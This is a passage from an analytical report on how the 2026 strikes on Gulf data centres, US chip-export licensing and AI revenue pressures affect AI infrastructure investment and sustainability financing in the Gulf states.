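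On 15 September, 198 days after the first strike, AWS said it could not restore data stored only in one of the UAE zones. Its Bahrain region was effectively offline. According to Haranas, AWS was replacing the damaged infrastructure but gave no reopening date.

How customers fared depended mostly on their backups. Careem, a Dubai ride-hailing and delivery company, moved its systems overnight, according to daily.dev's *Amazon stuck with months of repairs after drone strikes on data centers*. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reports that customers with no copy elsewhere lost their data permanently. Two months after the strikes, AWS had waived an estimated $150 million in charges. That is less than 0.1% of Amazon's annual cloud revenue, but a small firm that lost its accounts might not survive.

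Some companies had backups but couldn't freely move their data abroad. In *When data centres become targets*, Jabbour cites a Reuters report on a UAE insurance platform that needed its regulator's approval to do so, because insurers have to keep their data in the country. Data-residency rules give the Gulf its best reason to build data centres at home, but they also made the attack more harmful. Jabbour proposes "emergency data mobility", a legal exception for defined crises. Regulators could go further and let companies keep an encrypted copy abroad at all times, with the key at home, so that the copy is already in place when an attack comes.

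### Who stayed and who held back

Gulf Construction's *Middle East data centre market on track to touch $11.4bn by 2031* summarises an analysis by the research firm Arizton, which lists Oracle's Dubai campus and a Pure Data Centres Group site in Abu Dhabi as two more places that Iran hit. Arizton reports rising insurance premiums, longer construction times and stricter checks before investment, and expects lenders and shareholders to demand higher returns. It still forecasts that annual investment in building data centres in the region will reach $11.39 billion by 2031, enough for about 1.1 GW a year at Turner & Townsend's price.

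The war is also changing where operators look for land. Arizton sees new interest in Salalah in southern Oman and in the area around Ankara, where the UAE operator Khazna plans a 100 MW campus. Both are farther from the fighting than Abu Dhabi, though Iran has missiles that can reach well beyond the Gulf. Several smaller sites are harder to destroy than one large campus, but spreading chips across sites suits inference better than training, which needs its chips close together.

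The UAE is considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware. Concrete and earth would protect the computers from drones. But a site has to release its heat outdoors, so its cooling towers or dry coolers would stay exposed, as would the substation. An attack on these would stop the site without destroying its data, which is a large improvement on what happened in March. The operator could speed up repairs by keeping spare fans, pumps and a transformer elsewhere.

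There is good evidence that many investors stayed. AWS is rebuilding, and Microsoft was still on track to open a Saudi cloud region in the last quarter of 2026, according to Arizton. Officials and executives at an Abu Dhabi conference in November were still discussing how to reach the UAE's target of 3 GW of AI capacity, according to The Datatech Times' *UAE AI infrastructure needs unified power, security and architecture* (2026). Arab News' *Head of International Data Center Authority to Asharq Al-Awsat* (2026) reports that in July the head of the authority, an industry body, expected Saudi Arabia to attract the most data centre investment in the region, followed by the UAE.

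Some of the largest commitments are weaker evidence than they look, because companies made them before the war. Microsoft's plan to invest $15.2 billion in the UAE runs from 2023 to 2029, and the company announced a 200 MW expansion there with G42 in November 2025. New contracts are a better test, because a company that hasn't signed anything loses little by waiting, while one with half-finished buildings loses a lot by leaving.

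The picture is worse by that test. Arizton found that some global investors had paused new commitments. Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had still not signed a lease at the 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, where it was expected to take a fifth of the capacity. The war may not be the main reason, since the plan was already nine months old when the fighting began. MEED's global forecast, *AI infrastructure boom faces power and finance test* (2026), reports recent setbacks to projects at OpenAI, Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and attributes them to shortages of power, equipment and labour. Still, the war gives a tenant that is short of money and can choose between Texas and Abu Dhabi another reason to choose Texas.

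Damage to data centres would hardly reduce the estimated $1 trillion, because the prototypes could run elsewhere. If Bahrain's sustainability tool lost every record, for example, small-firm owners could fill in the questionnaire again. The wider war is more serious because investors who demand higher returns in the region will also turn down some solar farms and water plants. That would reduce the $200 billion in bank finance, the $370 billion in public-sector investment and the $100 billion in partnership projects.

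The $90 billion in energy valuations is also at risk. Raising Saudi Aramco's discount rate from 10% to 10.5% would cut about $80 billion from its 2019 value of $1.7 trillion. Higher oil prices could offset this at companies that can still export. War would leave the $250 billion in avoided losses largely intact if that figure refers to climate damage, because war doesn't make floods or heatwaves less likely. However, software can't prevent flood damage to facilities that the war has already destroyed.

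### Licences for American chips

Alexander (2026) writes in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* that the American company Nvidia has nearly a monopoly on AI computing. The US government controls exports of the most advanced AI chips, including those made in Taiwan to American designs. Since October 2023 it has required licences for sales to the Gulf states, largely out of concern that the chips, or the computing power they provide, could reach China. The US Commerce Department decides on each application and can attach conditions on security and reporting.

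The US has approved far fewer chip exports than the headline deals envisaged. In May 2025, Reuters reported a preliminary agreement that would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. That November, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each, too few to fill the sites either company plans. If each chip and its share of the server draw 2 kilowatts, 35,000 chips need 70 MW. Humain's target for 2030 is 1.9 GW, about 27 times as much, and the first 200 MW of G42's Stargate UAE would take 100,000 chips.

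An authorisation only sets a maximum. The buyer still needs a place in Nvidia's order book and a hall with power and cooling. The clearest evidence of deliveries so far comes from American companies. Microsoft reported in November 2025 that it had the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the UAE and licences for another 60,400. The A100, released in 2020, is much slower than the GB300, so these figures equal far fewer of the newest chips. Oracle has announced a cluster of Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips in Abu Dhabi, according to Jabbour.

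Suppliers to the industry are less worried about chips. TradeArabia's *GCC's $93bn AI build-out to be 'decided by deployment not capital'* (2026) reports the view that money and access to advanced chips no longer hold the Gulf back, and that the difficulty now is powering, housing and operating the chips. The article features Submer, which sells cooling systems and so has a commercial interest in this view. PwC expects data centre spending to grow faster in the Middle East than anywhere else up to 2050 but considers the region vulnerable to disruptions in the global chip supply, according to Arab News' *Middle East set for fastest data-center growth through 2050* (2026). Such disruptions could leave buyers short of chips even if they have licences.

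Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Previously, a Chinese AI company that couldn't import Nvidia chips could rent them in another country. Gulf buyers already needed licences to import the chips, so for them the rule mainly limits which customers they can serve.

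Suppose a 200 MW site earns $2 billion a year and rents 30% of its computers to a Chinese company. Without a licence for that use, the site would have to replace $600 million in revenue a year. It would also have to check who each customer is acting for, since a company in Singapore or Dubai might be renting on behalf of one in Beijing. Chips from a Chinese maker such as Huawei would avoid the American rules, but if a Gulf company bought them, the US government could be less willing to approve its next Nvidia order.

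The rule could also help some Gulf operators. Johor in Malaysia, which has many Chinese customers, probably has more to lose. If the Gulf states can prove that they know who uses their computers, they have a better case for larger approvals. But they would be giving up a large market, and a later US government could still refuse.

A refusal to supply chips would barely affect four of the five components, because banks and ministries could still rent computers abroad. The energy valuations would be slightly more affected, because oil companies process huge seismic surveys and may have to keep that data in the country. Older chips would still do much of this work, but more slowly. Projects that sell computing to the world would suffer most, but the $1 trillion doesn't include them.

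### Six trillion dollars a year

Bain's annual technology report estimates that the AI industry will need about $6 trillion in revenue each year by 2031, according to TradeArabia's *AI infrastructure boom faces $6 trillion revenue challenge* (2026). The headline of The National's *AI industry needs to earn $6 trillion by 2031 to justify* (2026) could be misread as a cumulative total. AWS had revenue of $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or $169 billion at an annual rate, and the industry would need about 35 times that.

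Bain expects yearly infrastructure spending of up to $1.5 trillion, and the industry needs $4 of revenue for every $1 it spends. Much of that revenue never reaches data centre owners, because the software companies that serve the final customer have their own staff and other costs to pay for. The size and cost of data centres are also doubling every 12 to 16 months. At that pace, a campus that opens in three years will compete with sites five to eight times the size of today's.

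PwC forecasts that the Middle East will spend $1.1 trillion on data centres by 2050, or 3.5% of a world total of $31.6 trillion, which gives a rough idea of the Gulf's share. The same share of $6 trillion a year would be $210 billion, about 6% of the region's GDP in 2025. Customers in the region are unlikely to spend that much on AI by 2031, so most of the money would have to come from abroad.

The importance of this to a Gulf operator depends on who owns the chips. The operator risks only the building if a foreign tenant signs a 15-year lease and brings its own chips, but takes on far more risk if it buys the chips itself and rents them out by the hour. The example below is a 200 MW site with a $2 billion building that lasts 20 years and $6 billion of chips that last five. The chip and insurance costs are assumptions.

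| Yearly cost | Before the war: 8% return, insurance at 0.3% of value | After the strikes: 10% return, insurance at 1% of value |
|---|---|---|
| Building | $204 million | $235 million |
| Chips | $1,503 million | $1,583 million |
| Electricity | $175 million | $175 million |
| Insurance | $24 million | $80 million |
| Total | $1,906 million | $2,073 million |

In this example the war raises costs by about 9%, which a site with cheap electricity and full halls might absorb. Losing a tenant is much worse. If the site earns $2 billion when full and 30% of it is empty for a year, the operator loses $600 million of revenue and saves only about $50 million on electricity. The idle chips also lose a fifth of their useful life that year, because they become outdated even when nobody uses them. An operator can protect itself by signing tenants before it orders chips, though the tenants may then want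 a lower price.

Many of the likely tenants are borrowing heavily. MEED reports that Amazon had $173 billion of long-term debt by September 2026 and Alphabet $125 billion. If lenders become nervous, these companies may cancel foreign projects before domestic ones. But they are short of computing capacity now. In the same forecast, five American companies spend $1 trillion to $1.2 trillion in 2027, and global demand for AI data centre capacity rises from 32 GW to 75 GW in a year. If that happens, a Gulf operator with a finished site should fill it easily. The risk is greater for a site that opens in 2030 or 2031, when the revenue in Bain's estimate has to have arrived.

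### What state funds and oil can carry

The six Gulf states can wait longer than most investors. Alexander puts their state investment funds' assets at more than $5 trillion and their capital outflow in 2024 at $313 billion. He estimates that 1 GW of capacity costs $10 billion to $20 billion or more, while the example above comes to $40 billion with the newest chips. The UAE's 3 GW target would cost $60 billion at $20 billion per gigawatt and $120 billion at $40 billion. Spread over five years, that is $12 billion to $24 billion a year, or 4–8% of the Gulf's capital outflow in 2024.

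The Gulf's state funds can't put all their money into AI at home. They also support other industries and save for future generations, and much of their AI spending goes abroad. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has pledged tens of billions of dollars for American data centres. It also joined a Kuwaiti state fund and others in buying Aligned Data Centers, a US operator valued at $40 billion. These investments compete with domestic projects for money, but they also spread the risk, because an attack on the Gulf wouldn't damage data centres in America.

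Before the war, the International Monetary Fund expected the UAE's government to run surpluses of $158 billion over five years. Meeting the 3 GW target would cost between 38% and 76% of that. Changes in oil revenue could make the surplus larger or smaller. A country that exports 3 million barrels a day at $70 earns $210 million a day. If the price rises to $110 but war halves its exports, it earns $165 million. Saudi Arabia and the UAE can gain from a high price while the Strait of Hormuz is closed because they have pipelines to ports outside it, which Kuwait, Qatar and Bahrain lack. Alexander thinks some Gulf states could end up better off, and notes that the funds still receive dividends when government budgets are weak.

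State money can keep a site open without making it profitable. If the 200 MW site in the example loses $550 million a year because it is partly empty, a state fund can cover the loss for decades, but the country is poorer by that amount each year. There is a reasonable case for covering the loss for a while, as governments do with new ports and airports. A ministry could rent some of the space, and working computers are valuable to a country during a global shortage. The case weakens if the shortage ends and the chips are five years old.

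A financing squeeze would affect the five components mainly through competition for money. A Gulf fund that spends $60 billion on data centres can't put that money into wind farms or water recycling, which would reduce the $370 billion in public-sector investment and the $100 billion in partnership projects. The $200 billion in bank finance would shrink if banks lent heavily to data centres, although a loan to a solar farm that powers one could count as sustainable lending. The $90 billion in energy valuations could fall slightly, since data centres buy power, and the $250 billion in avoided losses would stay about the same.

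If overbuilding leaves the industry short of Bain's $6 trillion, it could help the region reach the Forum's $1 trillion estimate, because owners of half-empty data centres would have to cut their prices. Jabbour cites a Stanford finding that the cost of running a model as capable as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. A further fall in that cost would hurt the fund that owns the chips, but a bank in Cairo or a ministry in Rabat could use AI for less money.
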